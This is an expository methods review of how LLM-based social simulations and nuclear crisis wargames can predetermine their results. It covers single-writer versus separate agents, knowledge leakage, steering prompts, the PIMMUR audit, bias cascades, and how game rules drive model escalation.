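The result from the game alone is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Merrill and colleagues therefore tested their explanation on artificial epidemics, in which infections grew faster and faster until a public-health measure reversed the trend. More capable models again did worse (−0.62). When infections grew linearly before a similar fall, more capable models did better (+0.61), so the combination of accelerating growth and a reversal seems to cause the mistake.

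The same pattern appeared in real figures for COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the crash, and prices during hyperinflation. The researchers had chosen these cases because the growth was known to have ended. They did not use that criterion for their largest set, which covered 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories from 1928 to 1962. In that set, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. Influenza, which grew less explosively, did not show the reversal.

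In these tests, the models saw only unlabelled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and starting date of each COVID-19 series, the more capable models did better instead of worse. The researchers interpret this as an effect of knowledge about the subject, but the models might also have remembered how each outbreak developed. Models could not have remembered the outcomes of the artificial epidemics and the Freeciv games, so these simulations are useful for finding a weakness before looking for it in real data.

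Freeciv and the real world can expose the same weakness in a model without requiring the same skills, because doing well in Freeciv depends partly on knowing the game. Li, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol calculation tools and a manual with the game's formulas, the logic of its computer players, and regularities from 447 other worlds. Its overall score rose from 28 to 51, on a scale where 100 is the estimated best achievable result. The manual was useful because the computer players follow the same program in every game, whereas rebel commanders can change their tactics when they notice that the government is anticipating them.

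## What simulated people know and are told to do

When LLM players replace Freeciv's fixed programs, the designer has to decide what each player knows and what to tell it to do in the prompt. Each decision is a new way the designer can settle a result in advance.

### One writer or separate players

The quickest way to simulate a negotiation is to have a single LLM write the whole conversation. In the ceasefire example, the team would give one model the secret orders of both sides and ask for a transcript. Because the prompt would include the rebels' minimum demand, the model could have the government offer exactly what the rebels will accept, which a real government would have to guess.

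The alternative is to run a separate copy of the model for each side. Each copy sees only its own orders and what the other side says aloud.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared the two methods using Sotopia, a collection of 90 social situations and 40 characters with private goals. In one situation, a seller asks $100 for an antique chair and the buyer privately aims to pay $80. Script used one model to write both parts. Agents used two models and gave each one only its own character's goal and secrets. A third method, Mindreaders, also used separate models but gave each one the other character's private information too. The researchers ran 450 conversations per model with each method, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

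With both models tested, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, characters achieved their goals significantly better under Script and Mindreaders than under Agents. Seeing each other's information helped about as much as having a single writer when two characters had to find a mutual friend, but not when they had to haggle over a price. The single writer's characters always reached a deal, while separate players tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely. A team that used a single writer to estimate how often ceasefire talks succeed would largely predetermine the answer.

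Human judges found the scripted conversations more natural, probably in part because the separate players were long-winded. A believable transcript is therefore poor evidence that a simulation is sound. The two models are old, and current ones may negotiate better with partial information. The experiment compared ways of running a simulation, so it does not show how often real people would have reached a deal.

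### Players who should know nothing

Separate prompts keep the rebels' secret orders from the government player, but they cannot remove what the model learned in training. Telling a model to forget everything after a certain date often fails for this reason, and telling it to play someone who has never heard of a particular thing may fail too. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the resulting bias knowledge leakage. They studied simulated survey respondents, whose ratings are opinions with no correct answer, so a tester cannot detect a leak by noticing that an answer is suspiciously correct.

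The researchers therefore paired each real item with an invented twin. The twin of psyllium husk, a food supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". The real items were obscure supplements, skincare products, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organizations, each with a documented fact that was either favourable or unfavourable. The same simulated person rated both items in a pair from 1 to 7. If the person's ignorance were genuine, the two ratings should be about the same.

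The researchers generated 1,158 candidate twins, then discarded 697 that at least one tested model claimed to recognize, since an invented name might resemble something a model knows. The final set had 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable pairs. Five commercial models from OpenAI and Google completed 145,560 trials.

In the main condition, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. Favourable real items still scored 0.324 points higher than their twins (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). Of the 88 items, 72 scored above their twins, and the effect appeared in all five models. In a separate test, the researchers asked two of the models, still in character, whether they knew the real items. Neither claimed to know them in any of 96 questions. Asking a player what it knows is therefore no more reliable here than in a backtest.

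Unfavourable items showed a leak, but in opposite directions for household chemicals and brands. Real chemicals with a documented hazard scored 0.565 below their twins on how safe the product was to use at home. Real companies with a bad record scored 0.631 above invented ones on how likely the person was to buy from them. Because the average combined these opposite effects, unfavourable items differed from their twins by only 0.077 overall, which could be chance.

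A simple calculation separates two possible causes. Let *F* be the amount that familiarity adds to the rating of any real item, and let *S* be the amount that a documented fact adds if it is favourable or subtracts if it is unfavourable. The difference from the twin is then *F* + *S* for favourable items and *F* − *S* for unfavourable ones, so

*F* = (favourable difference + unfavourable difference)/2,

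*S* = (favourable difference − unfavourable difference)/2.

For household chemicals, the differences of 0.285 and −0.565 give *F* = −0.140 and *S* = 0.425, so knowledge of the facts seems to have the larger effect. For brands, the differences of 0.505 and 0.631 give *F* = 0.568 and *S* = −0.063, so familiarity seems to have the larger effect. These estimates assume that familiarity and facts affect both kinds of item equally strongly. The explanation is tentative because the researchers grouped the questions after seeing the results, and the groups differ in subject as well as wording. Still, it shows how a check that averages over different questions can miss a leak.

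Some of the difference may not come from memory. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", because "husk" is a real word that suggests a plant. The invented names also carry some hints. When the models played no character, the invented twins of favourable items scored 0.791 points higher than those of unfavourable items. The researchers had no ratings from people who really didn't know the items, so they can't say how much of the 0.324 is an error.

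The effect is also modest. A simulated expert free to use its knowledge rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. But adding more simulated respondents doesn't average out a small bias that they all share.

A similar leak could affect the ceasefire simulation if the mediator is a real diplomat. A rebel commander who is supposed to know nothing about the diplomat might still trust them because the diplomat's record was in the model's training data. The team could test for this by replacing the diplomat with an invented one and checking whether the commander behaves differently.

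### Instructions that contain the result

Some researchers write the behaviour they want to observe into the prompt. In 2024, Liu and colleagues simulated the spread of fake news among LLM players and studied their confirmation bias, the tendency to believe information that fits what one already believes. They wrote in the prompt that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that the player should "demonstrate a similar tendency". A player that follows this instruction will show the bias even if nothing else in the simulated society would have caused it.

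*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use LLMs, reran this experiment with and without the instruction. In each run, two of 30 players received a false story at the start, and the group discussed it over 20 rounds. The auditors used six stories and ran each three times. By the end, an average of 56% of players believed the story with the instruction in the prompt, and 33% without it. The auditors also tried the opposite instruction, telling players to favour information that contradicted their beliefs. Players given no instruction behaved more like these players than like those given the original instruction.

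The instruction therefore produced about two fifths of the belief in the original version. That does not make 33% a good estimate for real people, because removing the instruction reveals the model's default behaviour, which has its own biases. Without the instruction, players often used the model's own knowledge to reject stories. When a story made a false claim about hurricanes at the equator, they reasoned from basic geography. In nearly every run with scientific stories like this one, all the players disbelieved the story within five rounds. The auditors describe this as vigilance, but it could also be knowledge leakage, because the characters had different levels of education and some should not have known enough to reject the claim.

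### Experiments the model recognizes

Even a neutral prompt can give away the expected result if the model recognizes the experiment from its training data. The model may then reproduce the published finding. Human subjects can do the same. The psychologist Orne reported in 1959 that an effect he was studying appeared only in subjects who could say what the experimenter was looking for.

The auditors' example with LLMs is a simulation of social balance, the psychologist Heider's theory that a group of three is stable if all are friends or if two friends share an enemy. A later version also counts three mutual enemies as stable. In a 2024 simulation, Cisneros-Velarde told each LLM player who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another player would be positive or negative. All the models the auditors tested identified the experiment from these prompts, and players often cited Heider's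 theory in their reasoning.

The auditors then gave the players personalities and had them work out from conversation who liked whom. They also asked players to give their opinions in free text instead of choosing between "positive" and "negative". The share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%, with 640 runs of each version. Many players in the new version stayed friends with two people who disliked each other, contrary to the theory.

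It is less clear how much of this fall came from hiding the theory. The auditors introduced their changes in stages. Conversation alone made almost no difference, and adding personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points. With the theory hidden as well, the total drop was 26 points, so hiding it seems to account for roughly 12. The new version also measured opinions differently, using a program that classified the tone of each description as positive or negative. If the program counted politeness as friendship, some of the fall would be measurement error.

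### An audit of 576 studies

To find out how common such problems are, the auditors searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They checked 576 studies in 350 papers against six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The table gives the percentage of studies that met each one. The last column covers 104 studies of strategic interaction, such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma.

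| Requirement | What a study needed to pass | All studies | Strategic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Players have personal traits, backgrounds or roles | 85.4% | 80.2% |
| Interaction | One player's output affects another player | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Memory | Players retain something from earlier rounds | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Minimal control | Fewer than three of six LLM judges find steering in the prompt | 46.7% | 45.7% |
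| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six LLMs recognize the experiment | 37.7% | 17.3% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the results with human data | 36.1% | 32.3% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) passed on all six.

LLMs did most of the coding. To test recognition, the auditors gave six recent models the original instructions from each study and asked them to identify the experiment and the phenomenon it investigated. Three LLMs judged the answers. The models were right in 65.2% of all cases and about 84% of those involving strategic games. No study of the ultimatum or dictator game passed, probably because textbooks often describe these games and their rules are distinctive.

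This test measures whether a model can recognize an experiment when asked. A model that succeeds may not have thought of the experiment while playing, or may have recognized it and played no differently. Knowing a game can also be realistic, since many people know the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier models recognized 50.8% of experiments in the auditors' pilot, and the auditors take the rise to 65.2% as evidence that the problem grows with model ability. But the pilot covered a different set of 39 papers, so the rise may partly reflect the choice of studies.

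The auditors tested for steering by giving the same six models each study's prompt and goal, and asking whether the prompt pushed players towards the behaviour being studied. The models flagged 50.6% of the prompts, but results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 28% of prompts as neutral, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rated 73% as neutral.

The auditors also compared the models' verdicts with human ones for 33 simulations from 20 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. The human coders were two of the audit's authors, so the check was not independent.

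The models often misclassified personality descriptions as instructions that fixed the result. They may also have flagged necessary rules. In hidden-role games such as *Werewolf*, some players have to deceive the others, so an instruction to conceal one's role is part of the game, but only 13.3% of studies of these games passed the steering test. The 50.6% figure is therefore a rough estimate of the share of prompts that constrained the outcome.

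Many papers had published only part of their prompts. The auditors excluded missing information from the calculations, and they describe the pass rates as upper bounds because researchers who do not publish a prompt are probably less likely to meet the requirements. That is plausible, but the rates could still be too low, because every legitimate character description that a model wrongly flags lowers the pass rate for minimal control.

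### Three more reruns

Rerunning an experiment gives stronger evidence than judging its prompt, because it shows whether the suspected flaw affects the result. The auditors reran the studies of fake news and social balance, along with three others.

One was a version of the telephone game, in which 15 players pass a message along a chain. The original prompt told them to repeat it in their own words "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed this phrase, the message's meaning drifted faster across 100 chains. They found no significant difference between telling players to be as inaccurate as possible and giving no instruction about accuracy (*p* = 0.079), but this is weak evidence that the two versions were the same. The original phrase is a flaw if the simulation is meant to model gossip, but not necessarily if it is meant to model the actual game, because players normally try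 to repeat the message correctly.

Another rerun tested whether players conform to a group. In the original, a player saw a list of other players' answers to a multiple-choice question before answering. The auditors replaced the list with a discussion in which the others favoured a particular answer without revealing a count. Over 2,152 questions, the odds that the player switched answers were about one and a half times as high with the list as with the discussion. The auditors call the original effect an artefact of the experiment's design, but a weaker signal from the group might also reduce conformity among real people. People also see counts of others' choices in some real settings, such as online ratings.

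The last rerun examined how social networks grow. In the original, each new player saw how many friends the others had before choosing whom to befriend. A few players became very popular while most had few friends, as in many real networks. But the models also preferred certain names, so the original researchers had to shuffle the names to match real data. In the new version, newcomers talked with every existing player and chose friends based on their impressions. The uneven pattern remained without shuffling. Because the conversations were expensive, the auditors used only 300 players instead of the original 2,500, so they could detect only large differences in the pattern.

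The audit's abstract says reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under stricter conditions. The five reruns support a milder claim, since most effects weakened, one survived and none clearly reversed. The auditors chose to rerun studies with published code and a suspected flaw in the prompt or design, so the reruns cannot show how many of the 576 results would change.

### Character or imposed result

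Under the PIMMUR requirements, players need distinct characters, but their prompts must not steer them. To check whether an instruction steers the players, the auditors ask what would happen without it. If the simulation would still run but the reported effect would probably disappear, the instruction has imposed the result. In a study of rumours, "talk to your neighbours" passes this test because nothing can spread without it, while "act sceptically" fails.

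Whether a design choice is appropriate also depends on the research question. Making most players highly selfish would spoil a general study of how people contribute to a shared fund, but it would be appropriate in a study of how selfish people behave in that situation.

Similarly, the ceasefire team could describe the rebel commander as distrustful after two broken truces. This is a fair starting point if the team wants to know whether foreign monitors can reassure him, because the description leaves that open. But if the team wants to know how likely the truce is to hold, the description may largely decide the answer. The team would then have to vary the commander's attitude between runs, as it would any other hidden fact.

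The team could also use the auditors' practice of removing and then reversing an instruction, by running the simulation with a distrustful commander, one whose attitude the prompt leaves open, and a trusting one. If the truce collapses with the distrustful commander and holds with the trusting one whatever the government does, the commander's description determines the outcome. If monitors change the result in all three versions, that effect does not depend on the commander's assigned attitude.

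### Knowing an effect and failing to reproduce it

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias Cascade* that models often fail to reproduce effects they can predict correctly. This suggests that models don't simply act out the findings they know. If they did, they would reproduce famous experiments too well.

The researchers built simulations of 30 classic social experiments. Each experiment compares two conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether members of a group can punish those who contribute little to a shared fund. Eight models first predicted the direction of each effect from a description. The same models then played the participants, and the researchers checked whether each simulated effect matched the direction reported in the human study.

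The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so it runs from −1 to 1. The best model, GLM-5.3, predicted the right direction 92.0% of the time and the wrong one 7.3% of the time, for a score of 0.847. When it played the participants, its score fell to 0.453, because 66.0% of the effects went the right way, 20.7% went the wrong way, and the rest showed no difference. The other seven models also scored higher at prediction than at simulation.

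Zheng and colleagues explain this with two steps at which a simulation can go wrong. The first is from belief to action. In one of their invented examples, a policy raises the probability that people think cooperation is worthwhile from 25% to 75%. People cooperate only when they think so, so cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. The simulated players have the same beliefs but always cooperate, with or without the policy, perhaps because training made the model agreeable. The simulation therefore shows no effect.

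In a human study of votes on an online comment, an initial upvote led later readers to upvote more. A model correctly predicted this effect but did not reproduce it when it played 12 readers, who all upvoted the comment whether its score started at −1, 0 or +1.

The second step is from individual actions to the group's result. In another invented example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the first player repeats that choice in the next round. If the second player can't see the first one's choice, they also repeat their own, and the two match half the time. If they can see it, a human copies it and the pair always match, an improvement of 50 percentage points. A model that does the opposite never matches, a loss of 50 points. Yet humans and models each choose 1 half the time in every condition, so comparing their individual choices would show no difference. In the same way, simulated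 commanders might attack as often as real ones, but in response to different events.

Interaction also mattered in a simulation of how a new behaviour spreads. The human study found that the behaviour spread further in a tightly clustered network than in a random one. In one simulated run, half of the players in both networks who heard about the behaviour adopted it. But in the clustered network, the players who linked the first group to everyone else declined, so only eight of the other 14 players heard about it. Final adoption was 29%, compared with 50% in the random network.

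Zheng and colleagues call it a bias cascade when such errors build up from one step to the next. They rated each experiment from 1 to 4 by how many stages separate the initial change from the final result. As evidence of the cascade, they report that simulations with more stages were less likely to reproduce the human effect.

This supports the theory only indirectly, because the researchers assigned the ratings and could not observe where each error arose. There are also large exceptions. Averaged across the models, a level 4 experiment on whether occasional contact helps a group solve problems got a perfect score of 1, while the comment votes, at level 1, scored 0, and an experiment on voluntary entry to public projects, at level 2, scored −0.8. The behaviour required may matter as much as the number of stages.

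The researchers also gave GLM-5.3's players the model's own prediction of the result, but the score rose only from 0.453 to 0.520, which could be chance. This seems to conflict with the audit's concern that models act out experiments they recognize. Knowing the result probably helps only when a player can see how to produce it. In the original social balance experiment, Heider's theory directly implies an answer for each player. In a network, a player who knows that a behaviour should spread widely still doesn't know whether to adopt it. Recognition is therefore a reason to test a simulation for bias, but it doesn't by itself show that a result is false.

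Rewording the prompt made a larger difference. The researchers rewrote the instruction that introduces the players' role in five ways, keeping roughly the same meaning. GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across these versions, a spread nearly as large as the original gap between prediction and simulation. The best version still scored well below the 0.847 for prediction.

The prediction scores may be inflated, since a model may have memorized the published results of such well-known experiments. The simulations also reduce each experiment to a simple set of rules. The researchers did not have people play these simplified versions, and people might not have reproduced all of the original effects either.

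Zheng and colleagues checked whether their simulated environments could produce the human effects. They gave GLM-5.3 full information about how each environment worked and had it write fixed rules for the players. Players following these rules scored 0.853, so the environments did not prevent the effects from appearing. But this high score does not show that the rules capture how people behave, because a model that knows the expected effect and how the environment works can write rules that predetermine the result.

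## How the design of a crisis wargame shapes its result

A wargame simulates a conflict. Its players make decisions for the opposing sides and then face the consequences. Governments and researchers use wargames to study crises that have little real-world evidence, such as a confrontation between two nuclear powers. LLMs now play some of these games, and several studies have found them quick to escalate, moving to more severe threats or more violence. It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour comes from the models and how much from the rules of the games.

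### The parts of a wargame

The scenario describes the starting position and the stakes. Each player has objectives, and the available moves limit how the player can pursue them. During adjudication, an umpire or a program decides what the moves lead to. The stopping rule determines when the game ends and often who has won.

In the ceasefire example, rewarding the rebels only for territory could decide the result in advance, and so could any other part of the game. If the rebels learn from the scenario that the government is about to attack, they have a reason to strike first. A menu of moves with ten kinds of attack and one kind of negotiation favours fighting, and so does an umpire who awards ground to whichever side uses more force. If the side with more territory on day 90 wins, a player who is behind on day 89 loses nothing by attacking.

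In games between people, a group of non-players called the white cell often adjudicates. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that a white cell can steer a game towards a result the sponsor wants, for example to justify a weapons programme.

The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a large exercise by the American armed forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing side, and sank much of the simulated American fleet in a surprise attack early in the exercise. The organisers restored the ships, restarted play and restricted what Red could do, and the American side won. The command that ran the exercise acknowledged in its report that it had constrained Red until the ending was scripted. Stopping after a few days would have wasted the rest of an expensive programme, but the restrictions meant that the American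 victory was no evidence that the same plans would defeat an opponent who could act freely.

### Eight invented nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with LLM players, in which one model played eight nations named after colours. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A second model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. They ran ten games for each combination of five models and three scenarios.

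All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, but each game contained so many actions that this averaged 1.2 strikes per game. GPT-3.5 appears much more dangerous when its strikes are reported per game than as a share of its actions.

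The neutral scenario began without an attack, but the nations' goals already conflicted. For instance, Orange wanted to recover its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions". When Rivera and colleagues removed the goals, the average scores of the three models they tested did not change significantly, although GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. This is only weak evidence that goals are unimportant, because the prompts still included the nations' histories, with their old tensions, and ten games per version could easily miss a moderate effect.

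### A nuclear crisis with a winner

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a two-player game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed.

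The players chose from 30 actions based on strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which ranks steps in a conflict by severity. Payne numbered the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The players saw the descriptions but not the numbers.

Tactical nuclear use occurred in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The rates for individual models were lower because one side could escalate without the other. Claude reached this level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two the game's accident rule turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. No player chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder.

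The 95% figure may overstate how often players deliberately used a weapon. Payne counts any action numbered 450 or higher as tactical use, but two of the six actions in that range are threats. In action 850, a player threatens major cities and demands surrender, and in action 950, it gives a last warning before a strike. Claude once explained that it had chosen 850 to put pressure on its opponent "while staying below actual nuclear use". Accidents may also have contributed, because any nuclear-level action, even announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. A player who only moved nuclear weapons forward could therefore end up firing one.

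The 95% figure also depends on the length of the games. They averaged nearly 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of reaching 450, at least one would do so in 96% of games. So about 95% of games could reach that level even if players stayed below it in nine out of ten choices.

### Rules that reward escalation

After each turn, Payne's program gave territory to the side that had chosen the more severe action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions' severity scores. A player who made a concession while the other side attacked lost territory, and a lead of five points won the game. The players could not see the scores, but they saw the results of earlier turns and could learn that force gained territory. Nuclear fighting also destroyed both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. The rules treated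 a full nuclear attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn.

Under another rule, the program scored threats against cities as if they were much milder, at 350 instead of 850 or 950, until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne included this rule to preserve the difference between threatening and acting, but it also gave players a reason to launch a small nuclear strike before making their strongest threats.

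Payne is puzzled that the models never made concessions, and suggests that training may make surrender hard for them or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The territory rule is a simpler explanation, but it did not determine every choice. GPT-5.2 often held back in games without a deadline, even when it was losing.

Some scenarios also gave players the reasoning that the study then reported. Players in the first-strike scenario read that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The scenarios about a rising power tested power transition theory, which holds that war becomes more likely when a challenger catches up with a dominant state. Players in all of these games reasoned that their opportunity might not return, which Payne counts as support for the theory. But Claude, playing the rising power, attributed this phrase to its instructions and cited it as a reason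 to press its advantage. The model was therefore following its briefing, so its reasoning provides little independent support for the theory.

The stopping rule seems to have mattered most for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level one time in six and lost every game against another model. When the game ended at a fixed turn and the side with more territory won, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat".

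The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some much more threatening, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce the deadline. This suggests that the deadline was a cause, but a firm test would require running every scenario with and without one.

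### Players who set their own goals

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a series of games in which Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations with a long-running border dispute, entered a military crisis. In the first version, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

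League and Dawson's experiment was very small. They mention "just a few runs each" in one place and a "three-run study" in another, so there may have been only one game per version. Even that would suggest that their game differed from Payne's. If every game had a 95% chance of nuclear use, two peaceful games in a row would have only a 1 in 400 chance.

The evidence that the objective caused the change is much weaker. If nuclear use had a 50% chance in all three versions, playing each version once would produce peace, peace, war one time in eight. Red may also have kept its new weapons in the third version, in which case the experiment cannot show whether the objective would have led to nuclear use without them.

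League and Dawson also point out that their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways, which complicates the comparison. Their players began without assigned goals and could invent their own moves. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered, and the territory rule and the deadlines may have mattered too.

### The model, its training text or the game

Three explanations for the escalation are in play, and there is evidence for each.

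The first is the model's disposition, a tendency it carries from one game to another. Payne's scenario about a wavering alliance supports this, because the same rules led to very different games. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details.

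Rivera's study supports this conclusion. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without this stage of training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, while the ordinary GPT-4 never did. But some of those strikes may reflect confusion about the task, because GPT-4-Base sometimes wrote "blahblah blahblah blah" or the opening text of *Star Wars* when prompted for its private reasoning.

A model's disposition could come from its training text. Rivera and colleagues suggest that academic work on international relations covers how conflicts escalate far more than how they calm down, so models may learn more about escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie make a similar argument in an essay that League and Dawson respond to. The hypothesis is plausible, but none of these wargames tested it. Researchers could test it directly by training otherwise identical models on different collections of text.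 League and Dawson propose an easier test, which is to give a model the same crisis in English, Mandarin and Russian. They cite research showing that if a country's state controls the press, models give answers friendlier to its government when prompted in that country's language.

League and Dawson favour the structure of the game as the explanation, and Payne's territory rule and deadlines further support it. A small change to the instructions can also have a large effect. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The average escalation score was 6.37. When they asked each nation to write down its thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before acting, the score fell by 57%, to 2.76. A request to balance objectives against unwanted reactions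 reduced the score by 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by 8%.

Telling the model to think about de-escalation steers the result, just as telling it to act on confirmation bias does. The experiment shows that users can make this model less aggressive, but it does not show how the model would behave under a neutral prompt. It also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives.

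The explanations can all be partly true. GPT-5.2 may tend towards restraint until it faces a deadline, and its training text may then determine what it does. A study has to vary both the model and the rules to measure how much each contributes.

### Separating objectives from move format

League and Dawson propose an experiment on the two differences they could not separate. It would consist of a few hundred games, all using the same scenario and the same fixed version of a model. In half the games the players would set their own goals, and in the other half the game would assign them. Within each half, some players would choose moves from a menu and others would describe moves freely.

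The invented figures below show the share of games with nuclear use under four possible results.

| Possible result | Own goals, free moves | Own goals, menu | Assigned goals, free moves | Assigned goals, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the objective matters | 5% | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| Only the menu matters | 5% | 85% | 5% | 85% |
| Both matter separately | 5% | 35% | 55% | 85% |
| They matter mainly together | 5% | 10% | 25% | 85% |

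The first column has the same value in every row, and so does the last. Therefore, comparing a game that has free moves and self-chosen goals with one that has a menu of moves and assigned goals cannot distinguish the four results, however many times researchers play each game. The comparison of League and Dawson's first version with Payne's study has this weakness.

The middle columns show the separate effects. In the third row, assigning an objective adds 50 percentage points and the menu adds 30. Together they add 80, which is the sum of the two. In the last row, the objective alone adds 20 points and the menu alone adds 5, but together they add 80. The remaining 55 points are the joint effect, or interaction, which appears only when both are present. This could happen if an objective gave players a reason to escalate and the menu suggested a nuclear strike as a way to do it. In general,

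joint effect = (both) − (objective only) − (menu only) + (neither).

For the last row, the joint effect is 85 − 25 − 10 + 5 = 55 points. With 100 games of each of the four versions, the standard error of that estimate would be about 7 points, so an effect of 55 points would be clear but one of 10 points could be missed.

Nuclear use occurred in League and Dawson's third version with free moves, which counts against the second row. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's games without deadlines, which suggests that a menu is not always enough.

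Move format is difficult to change without also changing how moves are interpreted. A menu choice such as "limited nuclear use" needs no interpretation, but when a player writes that it will "put all forces on the highest alert and respond to any provocation", someone has to decide what that amounts to. A cautious umpire could make free moves look peaceful. The researchers could reduce this problem by having several independent judges place each free move on the ladder without knowing which version it came from, then applying the same rules to both formats.

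### Replaying the record

A player can also produce a fixed result by repeating history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. They call this recitation, meaning that a model repeats a familiar sequence instead of working out a move from the current situation. Memorised outcomes also spoil forecasting tests, but here the model's memory determines what happens in the simulated world.

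The invasion is a problem because the player ignored the state of the game. A French player with a strong army and a hostile Russia might have good reasons to invade. If France has already lost its army or made a lasting peace with Russia, the same move suggests that the date or the names prompted the player to repeat remembered history. League and Dawson do not report how many games they ran or how far these departed from history, so it is unclear how general the behaviour is.

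League and Dawson propose to find the point at which a model stops following the historical record. The first game would match history exactly, and later ones would gradually depart from it. In one version, Russia might keep to Napoleon's blockade of British trade, removing one of his reasons for war. In the next, most of the French army might be tied down in Spain. Another could keep the same strategic position but use invented names and dates. If the model still invades when the reasons for war are gone but stops when the names change, it is probably reciting history. League and Dawson would also vary how much the model is told about the state of the game, because they expect detailed information to encourage new moves.

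Payne faced a similar objection because the leaders in his wargame resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. He replies that players copying the Cold War would have managed the crisis carefully and avoided nuclear war, and his players did neither. He also had each model play both sides. This is a reasonable argument that the models were not reciting historical events, but they might still have borrowed from the large literature on how a nuclear war could begin.

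### What repetition can measure

The difficulty of repeating games has been one of the main obstacles in human wargaming, but LLMs can easily play a game hundreds of times. Goldblum and Reddie note that organisers usually play a traditional wargame only once, so they have nothing to compare the result with. They recommend repeating games with and without the factor of interest. In their own experiments with human players, using a game called SIGNAL, they varied access to low-yield nuclear weapons and found some support for the theory that such weapons make nuclear use more likely. League and Dawson saw no such effect when they armed Red, but they ran too few games for the difference to mean much.

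Running more games cannot remove a bias that every game shares, just as more runs cannot correct a wrong accident rate in the ceasefire simulation. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise reading that is still too high.

Suppose real rebel commanders in the ceasefire team's situation would resume fighting in 20% of cases, while a model does so in 50%. With ten games, the estimate of the model's rate would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Running a thousand games would reduce that to 1.6 points, and the estimate would settle near 50%. The team still couldn't learn from those games that the rate for real commanders is 20%.

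The team could add other models, and large differences between them would show that at least some are biased. Agreement would be less informative, because the models may have learned from much of the same text. League and Dawson therefore want to check AI players against something outside the models, such as mathematically optimal play, historical cases or human players. None of these checks is sufficient for simulations of nuclear war, because two nuclear powers have never fought one.

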